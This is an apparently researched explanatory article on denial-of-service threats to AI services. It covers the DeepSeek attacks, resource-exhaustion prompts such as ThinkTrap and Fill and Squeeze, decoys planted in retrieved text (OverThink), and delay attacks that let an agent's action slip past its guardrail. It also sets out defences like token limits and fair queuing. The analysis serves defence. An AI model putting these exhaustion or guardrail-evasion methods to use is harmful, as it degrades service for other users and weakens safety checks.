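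The filtering has to be automatic because most attacks end before a person could respond. Filters that monitor each address separately can miss an attack that spreads its traffic across a block of addresses, a method called carpet bombing. Netscout found it in 4.54% of attacks in the first half of 2026.

The owner also has to hide the address of the origin server, the machine that runs the service. Anyone who looks up the service's name should find only the filtering network's address. An attacker who learns the origin's address, perhaps from an old DNS record, can send traffic straight to it. Even if the origin refuses connections from anyone but the filtering network, a large flood will still fill its internet link. A private connection between the origin and the filtering network avoids this.

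A company that filters traffic for an AI service usually has to decrypt web requests to examine them, so it becomes another company that could read users' prompts.

### Why bot detection helps less at an API

Websites often try to block automated visitors, for example by showing a puzzle that people can solve more easily than programs or by checking whether the visitor has a normal browser. These checks can protect a chatbot's web page, but they don't suit a model API, whose legitimate callers are mostly programs. These programs have no browser and may send requests all night, and a customer who starts a large job can multiply its traffic within seconds. Blocking such behaviour would block paying customers.

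The gateway can instead use the API key to compare each caller's traffic with that caller's past behaviour and limit it. This doesn't help with requests without a valid key, which the provider has to reject using as few resources as possible, ideally at the network edge.

Blocking traffic by location also works poorly. TechRadar's *Hackers can now launch massive 2Tbps attacks* (2026) reports that the largest botnet tracked by the security company Qrator grew from 1.33 million to 13.5 million devices in about a year, most of them in the United States, Brazil and India. A provider can't block those countries without also blocking any customers it has there.

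### The attacks on DeepSeek

In November 2023, OpenAI attributed a series of ChatGPT and API outages to abnormal traffic that looked like a DDoS attack. Outside researchers published much more about the attacks on the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025.

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January, and its app soon topped Apple's US chart of free apps. *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025), by the Chinese security company NSFOCUS, lists the attacks on DeepSeek that the company detected, all of which used reflection.

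| Start (Beijing time) | Target | Services used for reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January, 23:21 | Chat | Clock servers (NTP) and device discovery (SSDP) |
| 25 January, 11:18 | Chat | Same |
| 25 January, 15:33 | API | Clock servers and memcached, a data store for websites |
| 26 January, 13:12 | API | Same |
| 27 January, 18:09 | API | Same |
| 28 January, 13:12 and 15:01 | Main website, API and chat | Clock servers, CLDAP and others |

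The three waves against the API's address lasted 35 minutes on average, and those against the chat service lasted over an hour. Just after midnight on 28 January, Beijing time, DeepSeek confirmed large-scale malicious attacks and moved its services to a new address. The attackers targeted the new address that afternoon.

NSFOCUS takes this as evidence of a highly professional team, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek had to publish the new address for its users, so anyone could have looked it up. An attack program aimed at the name "api.deepseek.com" might also have followed the change automatically. The new attacks came about 13 hours after DeepSeek's announcement, which isn't especially fast.

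XLab, another Chinese security firm, described a longer campaign in Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025). It saw suspected web-request attacks from 3 January, over two weeks before R1's release. From 20 January the attackers mainly used reflection attacks. On 27 January they switched mainly to web requests that were harder to filter because they imitated normal users and passed through proxies. Early on 28 January, someone also began trying large numbers of passwords.

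NSFOCUS still recorded reflection attacks on 28 January, although XLab considered web requests the main method that day. Both firms may be right, since they may have seen different parts of the traffic. DeepSeek did not describe the attacks or name a suspect, according to TechTarget (2025).

DeepSeek responded by temporarily limiting new registrations to mobile numbers with China's +86 country code. This made it harder to create accounts in bulk, but it also shut out most new users abroad, where the company had just become famous. The attack could therefore keep those users away without taking the chatbot offline.

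The API platform was still unavailable on the morning of 29 January. The three attack waves NSFOCUS saw against the API's original address lasted under two hours in total, so they probably don't explain the whole disruption. Web-request floods may account for some of it, and services can take hours or days to recover even from short attacks. Demand was also rising quickly, and Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s Sudden Fame Strains Its Systems and Draws Attacks* (2025) gives both causes in its headline. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the outage was due to attacks and how much to new users.

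### Why addresses don't identify the attacker

NSFOCUS traced 20% of the attack infrastructure to the United States, 17% to the United Kingdom and 9% to Australia. In a reflection attack, however, the victim sees the addresses of the servers that replied, whose owners usually don't know about the misuse. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of where the attackers were.

Botnets and proxies hide attackers in a similar way, because the traffic comes from a hacked camera or television, or from a proxy that forwards it for a customer. XLab found that all the addresses behind the password guessing were in the United States, but half belonged to virtual private networks (VPNs), which let users anywhere in the world appear to be there.

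Identifying the botnet used in an attack doesn't identify the attacker. XLab named two botnets in the DeepSeek attacks, RapperBot and HailBot. Antiy's *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to Attacks on Deepseek* explains that both descend from Mirai, a program for taking over devices, and that anyone can adapt Mirai because its source code leaked in 2016. A botnet's operator may also rent it to others. Yoachimik and Pacheco say that customers can rent part of Aisuru, the botnet linked to the record attack, for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.

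Attackers can easily plant false clues to their identity in the software. HailBot displays the words "hail china mainland" when it runs, which Antiy, a Chinese company, considers an attempt to frame China. Early copies of RapperBot contained a link to a rap video, and Antiy describes at some length the American music channel that hosted it. That link could also have been planted, so it is not evidence of an American attacker.

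### Telling an attack from a failure

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed within about half an hour of each other. Users sent more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT alone to Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, according to *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* in International Business Times. Many people wondered whether the failures had a common cause.

The operators gave separate explanations. OpenAI blamed a routing error and said it had fixed it within about an hour. SpaceX attributed Grok's failure to an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Anthropic reported elevated errors on several Claude models but didn't publish a detailed cause. The coding tool Cursor, which relies on Grok and Claude, also failed, and its developer blamed the problems at those two services. Nobody publicly identified a DDoS attack or a shared fault.

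The timing may have been a coincidence, or one failure may have contributed to another. When ChatGPT stops working, some of its users presumably try Claude or Grok, which then receive a surge of real requests. Programs that call a failed API often retry automatically, which adds traffic. From outside, this looks much like a web-request flood. The operator can check its records to see whether traffic rose before or after the servers failed, but outsiders rarely have access to them.

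The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026 was harder to interpret because the stated cause involved overload. Microsoft blamed a "latent defect" that left servers overwhelmed and unresponsive "under certain load conditions", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*. The source of the load is unclear from that statement. Either ordinary use or an attacker who knew about the defect could have triggered it.

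Protos (2026) reports that more than 80% of the service's gateway servers stopped responding and that the disruption to Outlook and Teams lasted nearly 24 hours. The outage also reportedly broke the connectors that link Microsoft 365 to OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI services. An assistant that needs access to a user's mailbox can therefore fail at its task even when the model is working normally.

Outages at the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA followed within days. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the outages were not a cyberattack, and the organisations mostly blamed faulty software, updates or maintenance. Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, objected that companies were ruling out an attack while admitting they didn't yet know the cause. His objection applies to the early statements but isn't evidence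 of an attack, and Microsoft later named a specific defect.

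## Requests designed to exhaust a model server

An attacker with a working account can exhaust an inference server without a flood of traffic by sending a few valid requests that each keep an accelerator busy for minutes.

### Why a short prompt can be expensive

A prompt's length is a poor guide to how much computation it requires because the server runs a separate pass through the model for every token of the answer. A 20-token prompt that leads to a 10,000-token answer requires about 10,000 passes.

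The request also fills part of the KV cache. For every token, each layer of the model stores two sets of numbers there, called keys and values, which the model uses to relate later tokens to that one. Each layer divides its keys and values among several KV heads, and the head dimension is the length of one head's key or value. Wang, Fan and colleagues give the memory as:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

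Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with about eight billion parameters, has 36 layers, eight KV heads and a head dimension of 128. It normally stores each value in two bytes:

2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes, or about 147 kB a token

A request whose prompt and answer add up to 32,768 tokens therefore needs about 4.8 GB.

Suppose the model runs on an accelerator with 48 GB of memory, such as Nvidia's L40S, and the inference server is allowed to use 90% of it, or 43.2 GB. The weights take up about 16.4 GB. The remaining 26.8 GB can hold about 182,000 tokens, which is enough for only five requests of 32,768 tokens each but more than 360 chats of 500 tokens each.

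Filling the cache takes time. Wang, Fan and colleagues measured about 35 milliseconds per output token for this model on an L40S that was not under attack. At that speed, an answer of nearly 32,768 tokens takes about 19 minutes.

Long answers also burden the server more than their price suggests. An answer ten times as long uses ten times as much memory by the end and takes ten times as long to generate. Memory multiplied by time therefore grows about a hundredfold, while a customer who pays per output token pays only ten times as much.

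### From sponge examples to prolonged reasoning

In 2021, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described sponge examples, inputs that make a neural network use as much time or energy as possible. A genetic algorithm can find them by randomly changing a group of inputs, keeping those that use the most time or energy, and combining these to produce the next group. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that sponge examples increased energy use and delay by up to 6,000 times in real translation services.

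Many language models of that period had one part that read the input and another that wrote the output. Some sponge examples exploited the connection between the two parts by packing many tokens into a short input. Li and colleagues point out that this doesn't work on models without that connection, including most of today's chatbots.

Later attacks tried to make the answer longer. A language model ends its answer by generating a special token, so an attacker can look for prompts that make this token less likely. Engorgio, a method from 2025, does this by calculating how changes to the prompt affect the token's probability. This calculation requires access to the model's internals, which the owner of a closed model doesn't provide.

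Attackers can also exploit reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps use output tokens and cache memory even if the user never reads them. OverThink, an attack that Abhinav Kumar and colleagues published in 2025, hides difficult decoy problems in documents that a model retrieves to answer a question, so the model works on the decoys as well as the question.

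OverThink's decoys had to be written by hand, but Wang, Cao and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to generate their attack prompts automatically. Their program splits ordinary maths problems into statements and a question, then swaps, removes or adds statements until the problems no longer make sense. Reasoning models often work through such a problem repeatedly instead of identifying it as unanswerable. The program favours versions that produce long answers with many signs of hesitation.

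The largest increase was on a set of competition problems, where DeepSeek-R1's longest answer grew 26.1-fold, from 467 to 12,206 tokens. The effect was usually much smaller. On the same problems, the average answer became about four times as long for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On simpler arithmetic problems, Gemini's average answer became only 1.3 times as long.

An attacker can also do most of the searching for such requests on a small open-weight model instead of paying for hundreds of queries to a commercial one. Wang, Cao and colleagues used Qwen3-14B to develop arithmetic problems that made the average answers of four other models 2.3 to 8.1 times as long. But they measured only answer length, not whether other users had to wait longer.

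### ThinkTrap

Li and colleagues designed ThinkTrap for closed models, where an outside attacker can count the tokens in an answer but can't see why one prompt produced a longer answer than another. Changing a single word may also make the length jump unpredictably, so it is hard to improve a prompt in small steps.

ThinkTrap gets around this by searching among lists of numbers. Language models represent each token as such a list, called an embedding. For a large model, the embeddings of a 100-token prompt may contain more than 400,000 numbers, too many to search efficiently. ThinkTrap starts with a much shorter list, *z*, and multiplies it by a fixed random matrix, *A*, to produce all the embeddings for a prompt:

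*E* = *Az*

The program replaces each embedding in *E* with the nearest real token from a public model's vocabulary. It sends the resulting text to the target model, counts the tokens in the answer and uses the most successful lists to choose the next ones. The attacker does all this before the attack, then sends the best prompts at a rate the service allows.

Li and colleagues tested the search on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. With prompts of only 20 tokens, ThinkTrap generally produced longer answers than four earlier methods on the same budget. The main exception was the small model Llama 3.2, on which a sponge attack did better at very low budgets. A search typically used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens and cost about two cents for DeepSeek-R1 and ten cents for Gemini.

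Li and colleagues stopped every answer in this test at 4,096 tokens, although the paper's subtitle mentions "infinite thinking". An answer that long would take up about 0.6 GB of cache on Qwen3-8B. The test therefore shows that cheap prompts can produce long answers from commercial models, but it doesn't show that the models would continue forever. Li and colleagues sent the commercial services only a limited number of trial queries and didn't try to slow them down.

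The prompts were also fairly specific to the model. When Li and colleagues tried prompts for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on other Llama models, the answers stayed below 800 tokens. The prompts worked much better on models trained on the same answers from DeepSeek-R1. An attacker may therefore have to repeat the search for each new target, though at these prices that is a minor obstacle.

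To measure the harm to other users, Li and colleagues attacked servers of their own. Besides the fall in throughput to about 1% of normal, they report that the wait for a first token rose up to a hundredfold. In the test they describe in most detail, they sent ten prompts a minute, which they say is a typical limit for a commercial API. Each prompt kept the server busy for about four minutes. The number of requests running at once is the arrival rate multiplied by how long each request takes:

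10 requests a minute × 4 minutes = 40 requests

One customer who obeyed the limit could therefore have about 40 requests running. These requests slowed each other down, so more of them accumulated. After 80 prompts, or about eight minutes, the server ran out of memory and many requests failed or timed out.

That server had four Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti cards, which are gaming cards from 2018 with 11 GB of memory each. It ran the model with Transformers, a library popular for research but not mainly meant for serving many users at once. The paper's introduction, however, describes a server with 16 Ascend accelerators and an attack of five requests a minute, so it isn't clear which machine produced the 1% figure.

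Old hardware can't explain all of Li and colleagues' results, though a company with newer accelerators and a dedicated inference server might cope better. They also attacked a 70-billion-parameter model that ran on MindIE serving software and eight Ascend 910B accelerators, each with 64 GB of memory. That service collapsed after several dozen prompts, even with a filter that stopped repetitive answers.

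### Why a long answer may not delay anyone else

Wang, Fan and colleagues argue that continuous batching makes attacks of this kind mostly slow down the attacker's own requests. Older servers often put requests into a fixed batch and finished all of them before starting the next. If one answer ran to 10,000 tokens and the others to 100, everyone in the queue had to wait for all 10,000 steps. A server with continuous batching replaces finished requests with waiting ones after every decoding step, so a long answer occupies one place in the batch without holding up the rest.

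Long prompts can also delay other users, because an accelerator busy with prefill may stop generating their answers. Many servers now split long prompts into pieces and process each piece alongside the other users' decoding steps. This lets the other users' answers continue but doesn't reduce the memory the long prompt needs.

Wang, Fan and colleagues tested continuous batching by running Qwen3-8B in vLLM on one L40S GPU, with up to 16 requests at a time. The hostile requests came from LoopLLM, an attack that makes a model repeat itself. Even when 50% to 75% of the requests were hostile, other users' time to first token rose by only about 3% to 5.7%.

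Their mathematical model gives a similar result. If the server has spare capacity and free memory, a hostile request adds at most this much to another user's average wait:

extra wait ≤ prefill time of the hostile request ÷ batch size

With a prefill time of 100 milliseconds and a batch of 16, the extra wait is at most 6.25 milliseconds. This limit does not depend on the length of the answer to the hostile request, so an attacker gains nothing by making the answer longer.

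Once generation had started, other users' answers slowed by about 5 milliseconds a token, or 7%. Each decoding step reads the stored keys and values of every running request, so steps take longer when the cache is fuller. An L40S can read about 864 GB a second, so reading a full cache of 26.8 GB would add about 31 milliseconds to every step, for every user.

The cache was probably never close to full in this test. If 16 requests share room for 182,000 tokens, each can reach about 11,000 tokens before the space runs out. The result is good evidence that a few long answers do little harm on a server with free memory, but it doesn't cover a server whose memory is full.

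### Filling the shared memory

Wang, Fan and colleagues designed an attack, Fill and Squeeze, that targets that weakness. In the "fill" stage, the attacker sends requests that produce long answers until the KV cache is nearly full. By default, if the first request in vLLM's waiting queue doesn't fit, the scheduler stops, even if a smaller request further back would fit. Engineers call this head-of-line blocking. The accelerator may have spare computing power, but no waiting request can use it until a running request releases enough memory.

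Running requests still need more memory with each token. When memory runs out, the scheduler preempts a request, interrupting it and taking back its memory. vLLM usually chooses the request that started most recently and puts it at the front of the queue. Newer versions discard the request's cache, so the server later has to reprocess the prompt and all the output so far. In the "squeeze" stage, the attacker uses smaller requests to push the server past its memory limit repeatedly.

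The attacker does much less work than the server. If the server interrupts a request that has reached 8,000 tokens, it has to repeat the work on all 8,000, while the attacker may have added only a few hundred. For very long requests, doubling the length can nearly quadruple the repeated work, though some servers can reduce this.

An outside attacker can estimate how full the cache is from the gaps between tokens in their own answers, because tokens arrive more slowly as it fills. In the laboratory, a small program that sorted cache use into ten levels was right 87% of the time.

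Wang, Fan and colleagues also tried this estimate on a company's production service, which ran a much larger Qwen3 model. The program was right 77% of the time when the service ran one copy of the model and 68% of the time when it alternated requests between two copies. They observed the service but did not attack it. They had its real memory readings, which an outside attacker would have to approximate by renting similar hardware and running the same type of model.

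The table shows other users' average wait for the first token, in seconds, when vLLM ran on a single accelerator. Wang, Fan and colleagues ran Fill and Squeeze once with ordinary-looking prompts and once with prompts from ExtendAttack. Like LoopLLM, ExtendAttack is an earlier attack designed only to produce long answers. It does this by giving the model many trivial decoding tasks.

| Model | No attack | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze, ordinary prompts | Fill and Squeeze, ExtendAttack prompts |
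|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 | 35.95 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 | 16.08 |

With ordinary prompts, Fill and Squeeze raised the average wait from 0.15 to about 11 seconds on Qwen3-8B and from 0.13 to about 98 seconds on Google's Gemma3-12B. On Qwen3-8B, the slowest 1% of requests waited about 400 seconds or more. Answers also arrived more slowly once they had started, at 194 milliseconds a token instead of 35.

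Both stages contributed to the delay. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, the average wait was about 12 seconds under the complete attack and 3.6 seconds under the fill stage alone. The squeeze stage alone had no effect because its small requests never filled the memory.

The table also weakens Wang, Fan and colleagues' claim that attacks based on long answers are largely ineffective. LoopLLM made the average wait on Qwen3-8B 12 times as long. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack did more harm than Fill and Squeeze with ordinary prompts. Neither attack adjusted to the server's state, but their long answers still filled its memory. vLLM preempted requests 1,104 times during the LoopLLM attack on Qwen3-8B and never without an attack.

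On that model, Fill and Squeeze caused only 618 preemptions but far longer waits than LoopLLM, so the number of preemptions doesn't explain the difference. Wang, Fan and colleagues attribute the long waits to head-of-line blocking, which fits these figures better.

Long answers were even more effective against SGLang, another inference server. On Gemma3-12B, LoopLLM raised the average wait to 267 seconds, compared with 212 for Fill and Squeeze. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack and Fill and Squeeze were almost equal, at about 58 and 55 seconds. Fill and Squeeze was clearly worse for other users only on Qwen3-8B.

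Wang, Fan and colleagues think this is because SGLang reserves space for up to 4,096 tokens of future output when it admits a request. On a server with space for 182,000 tokens, 44 requests that each reserve the full amount could take up all of it before generating much text. Reserving space is meant to prevent the server from running out of memory later, but it also lets an attacker block the queue sooner.

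The disagreement with Li and colleagues is therefore narrower than it appears. ThinkTrap's test server also failed when its memory ran out. A single long answer does little harm to other users on a modern server, but enough of them at once can stop new requests from starting, whether or not the attacker times them. Careful timing mainly lets the attacker do more damage with fewer requests. On Qwen3-8B, for example, Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack's prompts needed 73 requests and cost $0.42, while ExtendAttack alone used 529 and cost $0.92.

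### Where Fill and Squeeze stops working

Wang, Fan and colleagues assume a server with vLLM's default settings. All customers share one pool of memory without individual quotas, and the scheduler never skips a request that doesn't fit. The server also has to stream its answers so that the attacker can time the tokens. Output caps, memory quotas and fairer scheduling would each weaken the attack.

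Spreading the model over more accelerators also helps. When Wang, Fan and colleagues used four, an attack of the same strength did much less harm, and with eight it no longer worked. The attack also failed against Llama 3.1 8B, where other users waited about as long as they did without an attack. That model had a lower limit on total length and tended to finish its answers sooner.

The attack is easier during busy periods because ordinary users have already filled part of the cache. In a simulation based on records of real traffic, heavy use reduced the cost of the attack by about 40%. The attack also worked when requests were short, increasing the average wait on Qwen3-8B about 76-fold with short instructions, compared with 41-fold with longer conversations.

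All the attacks ran on one laboratory machine with eight L40S accelerators, and most used only one accelerator. A large provider spreads requests over many servers, so an attacker would have to fill the memory of all of them or delay only the customers whose requests went to the affected servers. If the provider limits each account, the attacker would also need several accounts, which the provider might still connect through a shared payment method or other details. The results are therefore more relevant to a small company with a default installation than to the largest AI services.

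### Attacks through text that a model reads

An attacker doesn't need an account if the model reads text written by strangers. The attacker only has to place a decoy like OverThink's in a web page or document and wait for an application to retrieve it. The application then sends the decoy to the model with its own valid key, so the provider charges the application's owner for the extra reasoning and counts it against the owner's quota.

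Suppose an application reads 10,000 pages a day, generates 1,000 output tokens for each and pays $10 per million output tokens. Its output normally costs $100 a day. If decoys on a tenth of the pages make the answers for those pages ten times as long, the daily cost rises to $190. The application still works, so its owner may not notice this denial-of-wallet attack until the bill arrives.

Agents are more exposed because they read outside text at many steps of a task, and a malicious tool can keep them working by prompting further calls. Many agents use a guardrail, often a second language model, to check each planned action for safety. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that text an agent reads can make a guardrail reason for far longer than usual and delay other agents that share the guardrail.

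The agent normally can't act until the guardrail has finished its check. The operator can set a time limit but must then decide what the agent does when a check exceeds it. If the agent goes ahead, an attacker can get an action past the guardrail by delaying the check. If the agent stops, the same delay makes it unavailable.

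## Limits, quotas and scheduling that keep a service available

An operator can limit how much computation each customer uses, even though it usually can't tell a hostile prompt from a hard question by reading it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes lists of common software risks, calls the lack of such limits Unbounded Consumption. According to Coralogix's *What Is Model Denial of Service (MDoS)?*, OWASP's 2023/24 list for language-model applications had a separate entry for model denial of service, which the 2025 edition merged into this broader category. The category also covers excessive bills and the copying of a model through its API.

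### What a rate limit should count

Gateways often limit a caller's rate with a method called a token bucket. The name is older than language models, and its "tokens" are permits to use the service, though a gateway can make one permit equal one token of text. Each caller has a bucket that holds at most *B* permits and refills at *r* permits a second. When a request arrives Δ*t* seconds after the last one, the gateway updates the number of permits in the bucket, *b*:

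*b* ← min(*B*, *b* + *r*Δ*t*)

If the request needs no more than the *b* permits left in the bucket, the gateway accepts it and subtracts the permits it needs. Otherwise the gateway rejects it, usually with error code 429 and a note on how long to wait. A caller can use at most *B* + *rT* permits in any *T* seconds, where *B* is the bucket's capacity and *r* is the number of permits added each second. For example, a bucket of 60,000 that refills at 1,000 a second allows a burst of 60,000 tokens but at most 660,000 in ten minutes.

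In the simplest version, every request uses one permit. Ten requests with answers of 32,768 tokens then use as many permits as ten with answers of 200 tokens, although their answers total about 164 times as many tokens (327,680 versus 2,000).

Limiting each customer's tokens fixes this, but the gateway has to decide whether to accept a request before it knows how long the answer will be. It can reserve enough of the customer's quota for the longest answer the request allows and return what isn't used, but this holds back customers who ask for a high maximum and rarely use it. It can also deduct the tokens afterwards, but then a caller can start many long answers before the first deduction. Either way, the gateway has to read token counts from the requests and answers, and Coralogix points out that a standard proxy only counts requests.

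Even a token limit doesn't fully account for the load from long answers, because they also hold cache memory for longer than short ones. Operators can therefore limit several things at once.

| Limit on | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | A flood of requests from one account | A few requests with very long answers |
| Tokens per minute | Heavy use over time | Long answers that hold memory for many minutes |
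| Requests running at once | Slow requests piling up | A few requests large enough to fill the cache |
| Cache memory per customer | One customer filling the cache | Several accounts filling it together |
| Tokens per answer | A single very long answer | Many answers of the permitted length |

Suppose a server's cache holds 182,000 tokens, as on the L40S running Qwen3-8B. A customer limited to five requests at once can still fill 90% of it if each request uses 32,768 tokens. A limit of 20% of the cache per customer, or 36,400 tokens, would allow only one such request at a time, or 72 chats of 500 tokens.

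### Capping the length of answers

Li and colleagues tested output caps on their server with four RTX 2080 Ti cards while sending it ten ThinkTrap prompts a minute. With a cap of 128 tokens, the service stayed stable. With 256 it still slowed significantly, and with 1,024 it did almost as badly as with no output cap. An answer of 128 tokens is only about 100 English words, so they conclude that a cap low enough to stop the attack would ruin the service.

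That threshold probably depends heavily on the server. With a cap of 256 output tokens per prompt, ten prompts a minute add at most 2,560 tokens a minute, or about 43 a second. Akamai's single card, running a model of similar size on software designed for serving, generated about 525 tokens a second for 32 users. A server that can't handle another 43 tokens a second would also struggle with a few ordinary customers.

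Much higher caps may be enough on a better server. In tests by Wang, Fan and colleagues, a limit of 8,192 tokens on the prompt and answer combined helped Llama 3.1 8B withstand the Fill and Squeeze attack. A 182,000-token cache can hold 22 requests of that length, but only five of 32,768 tokens.

Wang, Fan and colleagues don't consider hard token caps a lasting defence, because developers are moving towards models that can read a million tokens or more. A customer can't analyse a whole codebase under a cap of 8,192 tokens.

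### Refusing work early

Admission control means deciding which requests may start. Akamai's engineer fixed the 55-second waits mainly with one setting, which limited the server to at most eight requests at a time. Eight prompts of 4,000 tokens fill 32,000 of the 38,800 tokens that the server's cache can hold, leaving about 850 tokens for each answer. With the limit in place, the requests that had started ran at nearly normal speed, and the waits for the others stopped growing. Akamai doesn't publish the new waiting times.

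The right number depends on how long the prompts are. Eight prompts of 8,000 tokens would not fit in the same cache, so Akamai also recommends limiting the amount of text in each request.

Akamai recommends holding requests that can't start yet at the gateway, because the operator has little control over the inference server's own queue. The gateway can put paying customers first or use load shedding, which means rejecting requests that would have to wait too long.

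Load shedding, or rejecting some requests on arrival, is necessary if requests keep arriving faster than the server can finish them. If 12 arrive each second and the server finishes 10, the queue grows by two a second. After ten minutes, 1,200 requests are waiting and a new one waits two minutes. By then, many users have given up, but the server still spends time on their answers. If the gateway rejects two requests a second from the start, the queue stays short and most users get an answer promptly.

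### Dividing a busy server fairly

Admission control limits the total load but doesn't determine whose requests run. If the server takes requests in order of arrival, a customer who sends 1,000 at once delays everyone behind them. Limiting each customer's requests per minute reduces the problem, but Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) object in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* that it also holds customers back when the server has spare capacity.

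Fair queuing avoids this waste. When *n* customers compete for a server, each is guaranteed at least 1/*n* of its capacity, and the others can use whatever a customer leaves unused. Network equipment has long shared connections this way, but it can check the length of each packet before sending it. The length of a model's answer isn't known until the server has generated it.

Sheng and colleagues therefore count tokens as the server processes them. Their Virtual Token Counter works as follows:

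1. The scheduler keeps a counter for each customer, which records how much service that customer has received.
2. When there is room for another request, the scheduler finds the waiting customer with the lowest counter and starts that customer's oldest request.
3. It adds the prompt's tokens to the counter immediately and the output tokens as the model generates them. Output tokens count for more because the server has to generate them one at a time.
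4. When a customer with nothing in the queue sends a new request, the scheduler raises that customer's counter to at least the lowest counter among those already waiting.

Suppose each of tenant A's requests has 400 input tokens and 1,600 output tokens, and each of tenant B's has 40 and 160. If output tokens count double, each of A's requests adds 3,600 to A's counter and each of B's adds 360 to B's. For simplicity, the server runs one request at a time, both tenants always have requests waiting, and A goes first in a tie.

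| Step | What the server runs | A's counter | B's counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | One request from A | 3,600 | 0 |
| 2 | Ten requests from B | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 3 | One request from A | 7,200 | 3,600 |
| 4 | Ten requests from B | 7,200 | 7,200 |

If the server had simply alternated between the tenants' requests, A would have received ten times as much service as B.

If B stops sending requests, A can use the whole server, and A's counter rises to 72,000. If B resumed with its counter still at 7,200, the server would run 180 of B's requests before returning to A. The fourth rule prevents this by raising B's counter to 72,000, so an attacker can't stop sending requests for a day and then monopolize the server.

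Sheng and colleagues prove a limit on how unfair the result can be. While two customers both have requests waiting, the service they receive over any period differs by at most 2*U*, where

*U* = max(*w*ₚ × *L*, *w*_q × *M*)

Here *w*ₚ and *w*_q are the weights of input and output tokens, *L* is the longest permitted prompt, and *M* is the number of tokens that fit in a running batch. If a batch holds 182,000 tokens and the output weight is 2, the difference is at most 728,000, equivalent to about 11 answers of 32,768 tokens, however long the attack continues.

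The scheduler doesn't interrupt running requests, though. A customer who fills the memory while nobody else is waiting can keep it until those requests finish, which takes up to 19 minutes with Qwen3-8B on an L40S.

*Equinox* (2025) objects that customers who receive equal numbers of tokens don't necessarily receive equal service. It proposes two counters, one for the user's experience and one for the resources each customer uses. The scheduler balances them using predictions, which might be wrong for prompts designed to produce unexpectedly long answers.

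### Interrupting long answers and limiting memory

Li and colleagues tested a scheduler that follows the Virtual Token Counter but also interrupts a request once it has generated 1,024 tokens, saves its state and sends it to the back of the queue. They sent ten ThinkTrap prompts a minute to the same Ascend server that had collapsed despite a filter for repetitive text.

The service stayed available with the scheduler. The filter had also slowed the service before the attack took effect, because it had to check every answer. Li and colleagues show the scheduler's results only in a chart, without exact waiting times. They also say at one point that the server ended requests at the limit instead of requeuing them. If so, some of the protection came from shorter answers.

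The interruptions delay customers with long tasks. An answer of 10,000 tokens needs ten turns, so it may have to wait in the queue nine more times. Li and colleagues found that mathematical problems and planning tasks slowed down considerably. They also warn that several attackers at once could still congest the queue.

Wang, Fan and colleagues propose limiting each customer's share of the cache, so that no customer can fill it alone. They also suggest letting the scheduler skip a request that doesn't fit in the free memory. Suppose there is free memory for 3,000 tokens, the first request in the queue needs 8,000, and the ten behind it need 500 each. vLLM's default scheduler starts none of them, while one that skips ahead can start six. The large request may then wait indefinitely as smaller ones keep passing it, unless the scheduler stops skipping it after a certain time. An attacker could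 also fill the free memory with small requests.

Another proposal is to interrupt the request that uses the most memory instead of the newest one. This makes an attacker's long requests more likely to be interrupted, but also those of someone analysing a long report. A provider can also hide the server's state by sending output in larger pieces, so that attackers can't time individual tokens. Fill and Squeeze would then take more resources, but users' answers would appear less smoothly.

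Wang, Fan and colleagues didn't measure how well any of these changes work. They did test adding accelerators, which worked because the attacker had more memory to fill. The attacker kept paying for long answers without forcing the server to interrupt other users. But a real attacker could respond by sending more requests, and the operator has to pay for the extra accelerators even when nobody is attacking.

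Memory quotas cost the operator less but may exclude some legitimate work. A customer with a quota of 36,400 tokens can't process a 100,000-token document, even when the rest of the cache is empty. The operator could let customers borrow idle memory, but would then have to interrupt their work when others need the memory. It could also charge more for long tasks and run them on separate servers, so that an attack there doesn't delay ordinary chats.

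### Attackers with thousands of accounts

All of these limits depend on the operator being able to tell customers apart. Under fair queuing, an attacker with one account among 100 honest customers gets about 1% of a busy server, but an attacker with 900 accounts gets 90%.

Attackers do manage accounts on this scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to copy its models' hidden reasoning through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and later found related activity across a cluster of more than 15,000 users.

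Those 16,000 requests come to fewer than four per user over two days, so no reasonable per-account limit would have stopped them. If each of 15,000 accounts could send ten requests a minute, together they could send 150,000 a minute while staying within their limits.

OpenAI linked a core group of the users to people associated with the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that the company didn't offer hard evidence. The size of the cluster matters more here than who ran it. The operators wanted to copy a model rather than disrupt the service, but the same accounts could have sent prompts designed to exhaust the service's capacity.

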